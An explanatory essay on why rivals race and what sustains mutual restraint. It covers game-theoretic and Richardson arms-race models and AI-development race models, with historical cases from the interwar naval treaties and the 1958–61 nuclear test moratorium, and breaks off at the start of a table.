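# Reciprocal escalation and restraint agreements between rival developers of dangerous capabilities

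## Why rivals race, and what lets them stop together

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device, ending a halt in testing that it and the United States had kept since late 1958. Four days later President Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume, writing that the country had "no other choice" (Kennedy 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). When one rival resumes dangerous work, do the others have to follow, and what would let all of them hold back?

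The problem of getting rivals to stop racing has come up with battleships, germ weapons and artificial intelligence. A restraint agreement is an understanding, formal or not, under which rivals limit work that each could otherwise do. A resumption is one party's return to work that it had halted or promised to halt. Reciprocal escalation often follows, with each side stepping up its work in response to the other. Most of the theory grew out of two small games and a pair of equations, and economists have recently added models of companies racing to build AI.

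### Two games and a dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals must each decide whether to hold back or race. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. No hunter wants to leave as long as everyone else stays, but if he doubts the others, he will go for the rabbit to avoid being left with nothing. The ranking of outcomes differs from that of the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the top two.

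| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | best | second |
| Both hold back | second | best |
| Both race | third | third |
| It holds back, the rival races | worst | worst |

That small difference matters a great deal once one side resumes racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival follows at once, and no apology or explanation will persuade it to stop again, because racing was always the better choice for that round. Only the prospect of losing future cooperation could have kept either side from racing. In a stag hunt, the rival follows because it no longer trusts the other side, so proof that the resumption was a mistake, or was limited, might persuade both to stop again.

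Real decision makers do rank outcomes this way, though they sometimes leave one out. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

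The security dilemma in Jervis's title is a separate problem, and it can arise even between states that both want to be left alone. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A navy big enough to protect Britain's shipping was also big enough to threaten other countries' shipping. Leaders who miss this take the other side's reaction as proof of bad intentions. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, then US Secretary of State, agreeing with a senator in 1949 that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that logic, any Soviet objection was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. The security dilemma therefore predicts that if one side resumes as a precaution, its rival will see a threat, and the rival's response will look like a threat too.

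Jervis argues that how fast a state responds to a rival depends mostly on how badly it would be hurt if it held back and the rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that their country's margin of safety was wide enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. The programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

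Relying too heavily on the security dilemma is dangerous. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s, with the lessons of 1914 in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A rival may resume development because it is afraid or because it wants to win, and the resumption alone will often look the same in either case.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to write down how one side's arms feed the other's. In the notation of Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the equations are:

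dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, A and B, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so A builds faster when B has more. The term −ax is fatigue, the slowing caused by the cost of A's own arms. The constant g is grievance, the hostility A would feel even if B had no arms, and it can be negative if A is content. The second equation describes B in the same way, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

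Whether the race settles down depends on how ab compares with kl. Suppose A permanently adds one unit of arms. B's arms then settle l/b units higher, where B's extra fatigue cancels its extra alarm. Each unit B adds raises A's own resting level by k/a, so A's original unit leads it to add another kl/ab units. These successive increases shrink and die out if ab exceeds kl, but grow if kl exceeds ab.

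Setting both speeds to zero gives a balance point at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). Small departures from that point change over time like e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two roots of this equation are real, add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both roots are negative and every departure fades. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive and the departure grows.

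If a, b, g and h all equal 1 and neither side reacts to the other (k and l are 0), each side settles at 1 unit of arms. Each settles at 2 units when k and l are 0.5 and at 10 units when they are 0.9, but at 1.1 the two sides never settle.

So a one-off resumption causes a passing shock if the rivals feel the burden of arms more than they fear each other, but starts a runaway race if fear is stronger. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that if both sides scrap everything while the grievances g and h stay positive, they start building again immediately, because disarmament has not addressed the grievances. The notes also show that if fear outweighs the burden of arms, the two can race even when g and h are both negative, meaning that neither side has hostile intent. Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggression is really defensiveness.

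Jervis reached a similar condition by a different argument. When defence is cheaper than attack, a state can offset its rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own. The rival then responds with a still smaller build-up, and the race gradually stops.

The equations have a mixed record of describing real arms races. Richardson tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in total in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The growth fell almost exactly on the predicted line, but the line had only four points. Smith adds that exponential growth could just as well come from pressures inside each country, with no reaction to the rival. Later statisticians found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but that pattern also seems to have broken down at about the time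 both went nuclear. Richardson himself described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951) he called the treatment a caricature.

Delay makes matters worse, at least in one version of the model. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) have each side respond to past arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building take time. They proved that even when ab exceeds kl, a long enough delay destroys the balance and sets off growing swings in arms levels. In the example above, with k and l at 0.5 and time in years, the delay limit is just over one year. But the result depends on each country also being late in reacting to the cost of its *own* arms. If only the reaction to the rival is late, ab >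 kl is enough to calm the race at any delay. Studying the damage from discovering a rival's conduct late requires a different model, in which the parties do stop to think.

### How long cheating can go unseen

Suppose two rivals play a prisoner's dilemma many times. In each round, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one cheats by racing while the other holds back, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives the next round relative to the present one. It is low for a party that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

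Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for k rounds (this k counts rounds and has nothing to do with Richardson's), after which the victim finds out and both sides race for ever. The time between a violation and its discovery is the detection lag. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings in 5 a round for k rounds and 1 a round after that, for a total of (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good only if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, or:

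δ^k ≥ 0.5

If the victim notices cheating after one round, δ has to be at least 0.50; the minimum rises to 0.71 for a lag of two rounds and 0.84 for four. A party with a δ of 0.9 will keep its word if the lag is six rounds but cheat if it is seven, even though neither party has become greedier or more hostile.

Inspection helps by shortening the lag k. Jervis also recommends breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal gains less. If cheating yields 4 a round instead of 5, the condition falls to δ^k ≥ 1/3, so a four-round lag requires a δ of only 0.76.

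All this assumes that the victim can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating. If one round of cheating wins the contest outright, the cheater collects 5 in every round from then on. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − δ) against 3/(1 − δ) for restraint, so a developer does better by cheating however patient it is. Most real cases will lie in between. If cheating has a probability p of settling the contest before anyone discovers it, the condition for restraint becomes δ^k(1 − p) ≥ 0.5. With a one-round lag and a one-in-four chance of a decisive win, δ must be at least 0.67. If the chance is one in two or higher, the agreement fails even when cheating is discovered at the end of the round in which it occurs.

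The belief that a technology will give permanent victory to whoever gets it first does great harm to restraint. Even a false belief does this harm if someone with the means to cheat holds it.

In the example, one discovered violation ends cooperation for good, whereas real rivals sometimes resume cooperating. Real rivals also make mistakes, and if they had threatened to race forever after any violation, a single false alarm would end cooperation permanently.

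### A race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016), the best-known model of an AI race, starts from the idea of a decisive win. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe one, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for a team as a disaster.

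Each team then trades a better chance of winning against a greater chance of ruining the prize. Armstrong and colleagues worked out where this leads when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability (including their own), when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for e = 1 and µ = 2, a case in which capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution:

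| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

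Surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a leader without that information has no such prompt. In this model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is never higher than it would be if they knew more. When enmity and µ are both low, though, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to states and found that openness about capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, because rivals may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and race harder.

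Armstrong and colleagues were writing about knowledge of how *able* a rival is, whereas cooperation in the repeated game depends on knowing whether a rival is *keeping its promise*. Their result is therefore not a reason for rivals to avoid inspecting each other. Inspections are still hard to design, because an inspector may well learn both things at once, and knowledge of a rival's ability can make the race more dangerous even as knowledge of its compliance supports restraint. The bigger limitation of the model is that teams choose their safety level once, without seeing what the others choose and with no later round in which to punish anyone, so a restraint agreement could hardly get started.

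People playing a race game over several rounds seem to respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a small laboratory study, linked unsafe choices to the opponent's behaviour, to being behind, and to how the first round had gone. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings.

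The most useful reply to Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), adds time to the model. Two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Pacing means deliberately slowing down without halting all work. In this model, the firms pace by advancing only as fast as safety does.

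In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on how dangerous the race is. At low risk, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so they have no common interest in an agreement to pace. At intermediate risk, both would prefer to pace, but as in a stag hunt, racing is also self-sustaining, because a firm that slows down alone merely gives up its lead. At high risk, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so an all-out race is no longer self-sustaining. The model counts only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster and leaves out harm to everyone else, so a race can be rational for both firms and still be terrible for the public.

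The paper's next case hides each firm's progress until it deploys its model. In the intermediate range, pacing now survives only if the lag between progress and deployment is short enough, because a longer lag lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The tolerable lag grows with the danger. With the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations, and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is impossible below a risk of 0.5 per unit of time and possible at any lag when the risk is 1.0 or higher. In between, the longest lag that pacing can survive is 0.09 time units at a risk of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Shared danger therefore reduces the need for inspection, provided that the firms believe in the danger.

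However, faster detection can sometimes undermine restraint. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is irreversible and each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can break an agreement to stop early, because each firm loses little by continuing until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worth the risk again only when detection is much faster.

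## Naval limits between the wars, 1922–1938

After the First World War, the United States, Japan and Britain, all former allies, began competing to build battleships. Congress had approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) for the US Navy in 1916. Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, including four ships with 18-inch guns. Britain ordered four very large battlecruisers in 1921.

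Britain, the United States and Japan could not comfortably pay for their naval programmes. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, according to the defence website War on the Rocks, and Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, welcomed a deal that would leave "a little surplus for the future". Congress would probably never have funded the whole American programme. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, also saw a military gain, because mutual limits would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. If each government preferred stopping together to racing ahead alone at such a cost, they were in a stag hunt.

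### The battleship holiday

The five victorious naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), also names the ships each power could keep.

| Power | Capital ship cap (tons) | Ratio | Capital ships kept at first | Aircraft carrier cap (tons) |
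|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 18 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 22 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 60,000 |

The parties promised not to lay down any new capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with a few exceptions. The United States could finish two ships already under construction, Britain could build two new ones, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927, 1929 and 1931. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

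The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or not. They had six months to strip each ship of its guns, fire-control gear and either side armour or engines, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total at over 1.6 million tons, presumably counting unfinished ships. Each power could also convert two of its condemned hulls into aircraft carriers.

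Governments verified compliance with the limits by letter, without inspections. Each told the others when it had authorised a replacement ship, when it had laid the keel and how big the ship was.

Letters were enough because battleships are slow to build and hard to hide. A navy could lay down a replacement when the old ship was 17 years old and bring it into service when the old ship was 20, so the drafters evidently expected construction to take about three years. During that time the hull would sit in one of the few yards large enough for it, where foreign naval attachés could at least learn that it existed. A secret battleship gives its owner no advantage until it can sail, whereas a cheater in the previous section's repeated game gains in every round until the victim notices. Rivals who discover the ship halfway through construction can start building their own.

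Counting ships was easier than weighing them, though. The 35,000-ton limit rested on each builder's own figures.

The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, and similar limits applied to Hong Kong and Japanese islands such as Formosa. Fleets fight worse far from their bases, so a Japanese fleet with three-fifths of the American tonnage was stronger in its home waters than the ratio suggests. This gave defence an advantage over attack, which is Jervis's condition for a calmer arms race.

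### Competition moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could build.

*Lying to Ourselves* (Kuehn, 2023) reports that by 1930 Japan had nearly as many submarines and active destroyers as the United States and almost 80% as many cruisers, well above the 60% that the treaty allowed it in battleships. Japan had also built all the aircraft carrier tonnage it was allowed, while American civilian leaders delayed funding for theirs. Some of the competition shifted to training, especially for night fighting. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, an opponent of the navy minister who had signed the treaty, declared in 1922 that "war with America starts now".

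The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in battleship construction to the end of 1936 and limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also contained an escalator clause, which let parties exceed a limit once a rival had exceeded it. Japan invoked the clause in 1936 to keep some over-age submarines. According to a document from the State Department's Office of the Historian, an American official expressed appreciation because this settled an awkward question to everyone's satisfaction.

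Even the wider limits left room for competition. Japan built up to its allowance in each class and spent money on ships and weapons that neither treaty covered. Its navy could also build a force of land-based bombers, which no treaty restricted.

### Japan leaves

Any of the five parties to the Washington treaty could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, with 31 December 1936 as the earliest end date. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty expired on 31 December 1936. The 1930 limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines expired the same day.

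At a new conference in London in December 1935, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same tonnage for all. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, told senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that equal fleets would make Japan superior, because the powers differed in needs and vulnerability. This was a clear security dilemma, since Japan saw the ratio as permanent inferiority and the United States believed parity would give Japan supremacy in the Pacific. Japan's delegates walked out within weeks.

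Western leaders took this calmly because they expected to win any race. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the *Los Angeles Times*: "So now for a naval race!"

The two years' notice gave everyone, including Japan, time to prepare. Japanese designers were debating the guns for a new super-battleship in 1934 and 1935, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The limits were still in force, but they applied only to building or acquiring ships, so design work did not violate them.

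The United States resumed battleship building under a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only while named rivals also hold back. Congress had funded two battleships on condition that another signatory of the 1930 treaty started replacing its own first. Britain placed orders in July 1936, and France laid down the *Jean Bart* on 12 December. In *Statement by President Roosevelt* (1937), issued on 8 January, Roosevelt cited both actions and ordered the two ships. He also counted eight other capital ships under construction in France, Italy and Germany, but did not list Japan. He added that three American battleships would be more than 26 years old before the new ones were ready, a reason unrelated to rivals.

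### The escalator clause

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in London on 25 March 1936, without Japan. It set no limit on the total size of any fleet. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a battleship could displace 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns, and no party could lay a keel until four months after sending the others the ship's particulars. Since Japan could now build whatever it liked, the parties needed a way to respond without abandoning the whole agreement. Article 25 provided one:

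1. A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits.
2. A party that wants to respond notifies the others, stating exactly how far it means to depart from the limits and why.
3. The parties consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notification, every party may exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, unless they have agreed otherwise.

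Article 26 was easier to invoke but allowed less. If any "change of circumstances" affected a party's security, that party could change its building programme for that year, but the limits on ship size and guns still applied.

The treaty limited gun calibre to 14 inches, but if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted that limit by 1 April 1937, the maximum for everyone would rise to 16 inches, with no need for notice or consultation. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, wrote in State Department telegram *500.A15A5/851a* that the other main naval powers had agreed to 14 inches by January 1937. Japan replied that it opposed limiting types of ship without also limiting their numbers, and on 27 March it refused the 14-inch limit. In Parliament, the British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, rejected a suggestion that the treaty was now worth "practically nil" (Hansard, *HC Deb 07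 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70*, 1937).

In June 1937 the United States tried again to secure a 14-inch limit on battleship guns. The Northern Advocate's *U.S. Again Tries For 14-Inch Gun Limit* (1937) reported that Britain, France and Italy seemed willing to accept the limit, but Japan was not. On 10 July the United States announced "with the greatest reluctance" that its two new battleships would carry 16-inch guns. Britain had ordered its first two ships early so that it could lay their keels on the first legal day, and they kept their 14-inch guns, which were smaller than those planned for the American ships.

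The limit on battleship tonnage came next, and lifting it required evidence that Japan had exceeded it. On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to deny "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversize ships (Hansard, 7 February 1938). They said they would resume their freedom to build beyond the limit unless Japan gave explicit assurances. A week later, Japan refused to give them and also turned down talks on new limits.

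The three governments still had no proof that Japan was building such ships, and in early March the French said they could not confirm it. Hull (1938), in *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" and that Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection". The US Navy wanted to use Article 25 anyway because it lifted the size limits for good. According to Moffat, in *500.A15A5 Construction/128*, Davis preferred Article 26 because the United States could not certify what Japan had built. Hull then proposed getting around this by arguing that Japan's refusal to answer left the parties no choice but to accept the reports.

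Before the escalation, the Japanese ambassador in London went to the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances would make it unnecessary, according to Johnson, in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*. The British asked Japan to state that it was not building beyond the limits and did not intend to, to give its maximum tonnages and calibres, and to warn of any change. They were willing to give Japan similar information and not publish the figures. They doubted that Tokyo would agree, and no agreement followed.

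By 1 April the United States had formally notified the others. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported from Tokyo that Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did. Japan had laid the keel of a far bigger ship five months earlier.

Hull entered the consultation wanting no upper limit on tonnage. According to a report by Joseph Kennedy, the US ambassador (*500.A15A5 Construction/154*), Britain and France argued that even a high limit was better than none, because without one the continental navies might start building bigger ships too. In May Hull agreed to a limit, but no lower than 45,000 tons. The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June that set this limit and kept the 16-inch gun limit, and Germany signed a similar one with Britain. Hansard for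 30 June 1938 records that Britain promised to build nothing over 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same.

The limit rose by 10,000 tons less than five months after the first notes to Tokyo. The clause had kept the parties from competing without limits among themselves as they responded to Japan, but it did not restrain Japan.

### What anyone knew about the *Yamato*

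Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel at the Kure Navy Yard on 4 November 1937. The ship displaced 62,315 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns, according to Warships Research's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024). Its displacement was 78% over the old tonnage limit and 38% over the new one. The ship did not violate Japan's treaty limits, which had expired ten months before the keel was laid.

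Foreign observers had already suspected something like this. The US ambassador, Grew (1936), reported in *500.A15A5/846* that in December 1936 naval attachés in Tokyo thought ships of up to 50,000 tons possible, and that the British ambassador said Japan was testing 18-inch guns. In January 1938 the American attaché reported that two battleships of well over 35,000 tons were under construction. The British, German and French attachés guessed 45,000 tons, the Italian slightly more, and the Soviet barely over 35,000. The attachés expected 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps's account of US intelligence on the ships.

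American estimates of Japan's Yamato-class battleships then became less accurate. An attaché's report in November 1941 gave 40,000 tons, and in October 1942 the Office of Naval Intelligence gave 35,000. Japan encouraged these underestimates by labelling the guns "special type 40 cm", or about 16 inches. In February 1944 experts studying an aerial photograph of one of the ships worked out that it must displace at least 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical. That August the Office's weekly bulletin still listed the class at 40,000 tons.

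NavWeaps gives dated evidence that some intelligence officers had accepted by mid-1944 that *Yamato* had the larger guns, and that American staff were planning around 18.1-inch guns in April 1945. This evidence is more convincing than Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), which claims that the US Navy learned the true figures only after the war.

The detection lag therefore depends on what counts as detection. The Americans reported that Japan was building oversize ships about three months after the keel-laying, but took more than six years to work out how oversize they were. Invoking the escalator clause required only knowing that the ships were over the limit. Construction was also too slow for a breakout, meaning a useful lead gained before others could respond. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, the same year as the first two new American battleships.

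The mistakes about the ships also did the Americans less harm than they might have. According to *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis on American intelligence, they misjudged Japan's technology but correctly judged its industrial weakness, which mattered more in the long war they were planning.

### Delay or diversion?

Historians have argued about the treaties ever since. According to *The Washington Conference*, Harold and Margaret Sprout supported both sides in their 1940 history. They credited the conference with preventing a new arms race but thought it had also raised false hopes, which the democracies were slow to give up.

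There is strong evidence that the treaties delayed battleship construction. The United States commissioned a battleship in 1923 and did not start another until 1937. The historian Stephen Pelz dated the start of the race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the failure of the London conference, which implies that the limits had been holding the race back. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents the treaties as mutually beneficial, though it was arguing for a naval deal with the Soviet Union.

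Critics reply that the race had only moved to other classes of ship. According to a wartime U.S. Senate document, other nations rapidly built the classes that the Washington treaty did not limit, while the United States "practically abandoned all naval construction". Kuehn's figures for Japan support the first claim. The second is a criticism of Congress and the presidents of the time, since no treaty stopped the United States from building cruisers in the 1920s. In his 1934 *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt still endorsed the goal of building up to treaty strength, and he stressed that the bill itself did not fund any ships.

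The limits did little to reduce the American lead in battleships. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* calculates that by the early 1930s the US fleet's heavy guns could fire about 173% of the weight of metal that Japan's could, slightly more than the 5:3 ratio (about 167%). If the race had continued, Japan might well have ended up with more than three-fifths of the American strength.

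The Sprouts' worry about false hopes is harder to answer, because nobody can say how much Congress would have spent on the navy without the treaties. Japanese resentment is better documented. The ratio made the 1922 bargain possible, but it also gave Katō Kanji and his allies a grievance to organise around until they got Japan out of the treaties.

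## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and its collapse in 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 under a moratorium, a declared halt that any of them could end at any time. The Soviet Union ended it with about a day's notice. Japan, which was bound by a signed naval treaty, had given two years' notice before leaving.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American records. One American test in 1954 had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fear of fallout spread around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing on its own,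 which put pressure on the United States to do the same.

### A halt without inspectors

That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

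On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, 1958). He would extend the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms talks were making progress. All three countries hurried through some last tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

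The Soviet Union then kept testing for a few more days. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet tests stopped. If Eisenhower had punished the first violation by racing for ever, as the players do in the repeated game, the moratorium would have ended within a week.

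The talks soon ran into trouble. In January 1959 the United States announced that data from its latest underground tests suggested explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet delegates called this a diversion, and John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, admitted privately that they would see it as "a breach of faith". The new estimate was also wrong, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

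American scientists also found a way to hide a test, in theory. A bomb set off inside a huge cavern would shake the surrounding rock much less, so a 100-kiloton test could look like half a kiloton. Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed the idea for the government, noted that hiding even a 10-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. He doubted that it was practical but could not fault the theory. After hearing the findings, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

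Pressure to resume testing was growing in the United States too. Time's *the atom nuclear test debate* reported in late 1959 that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, wanted to start testing again, perhaps underground. On 29 December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced that the moratorium would expire in two days, leaving the United States "free to resume", and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. The United States continued to refrain from testing after the moratorium expired.

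The negotiators came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which the parties would have suspended while they studied how to detect them. The negotiators left the number of inspections and the length of that suspension to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of a deal at the summit.

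France had never joined the moratorium, and it exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. On 15 May 1961 Moscow threatened to resume testing if the French continued. An American delegate later pointed out that France had not tested since that threat, according to a declassified chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The French tests were a poor excuse for the Soviet Union to resume its own, but they showed how easily a country outside an agreement can give a participant an excuse to abandon it.

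### The Soviet Union resumes

On 21 June 1961 Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told a rally in Moscow that his country would resume testing as soon as the United States did. On 10 July he summoned his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would start again that autumn. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that they did not need more tests. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

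Khrushchev later claimed that scientists and the military had pushed him into resuming tests. He also wanted to look tough in the crisis over West Berlin, when the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States. American intelligence gave similar reasons in the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), which it completed on 7 September. It thought the most urgent technical motive was probably missile defence. It dated the decision to late July, about two weeks after it was actually made, and believed that work at the test sites had been under way for many months.

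When Moscow announced the resumption, it accused the United States of being about to test underground. The accusation had some basis. In late July Kennedy had ordered preparations for tests to take place no earlier than 1962. At a meeting in early August, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he said "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

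Nobody in Washington knew whether the Soviet Union was already cheating. In April Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Kennedy that catching a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". Some officials argued in May that the United States had to move ahead because it could not know what others would do, the same doubt that causes cooperation to break down in a stag hunt.

The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August. American intelligence had picked it up in advance, so the White House could reply about two hours later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The first explosion followed on 1 September. American acoustic sensors detected it almost immediately, and analysts guessed that its yield was about 150 kilotons. But the preparations had gone on for months without giving Washington a clear warning.

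In the next two months the Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests, most of them in the atmosphere. Kennedy gave that count in a televised address in March 1962, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). Fourteen of the tests had yields of about a megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total in that range to 30, compared with 20 for the United States before the moratorium. Over half of the series was for developing new weapons.

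The largest explosion came on 30 October, three days after the United Nations had appealed to Moscow to call it off. At 50 megatons, it was more than 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and accounts for about a tenth of the total yield of all nuclear tests. Sakharov's team had built the bomb in four months. It was designed for 100 megatons, but Sakharov replaced some of its uranium with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. He hoped the Soviet Union would learn so much from the series that it would never need another atmospheric series.

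### How fast the United States answered

| Date | Event | Days after first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1961 | First Soviet test | 0 |
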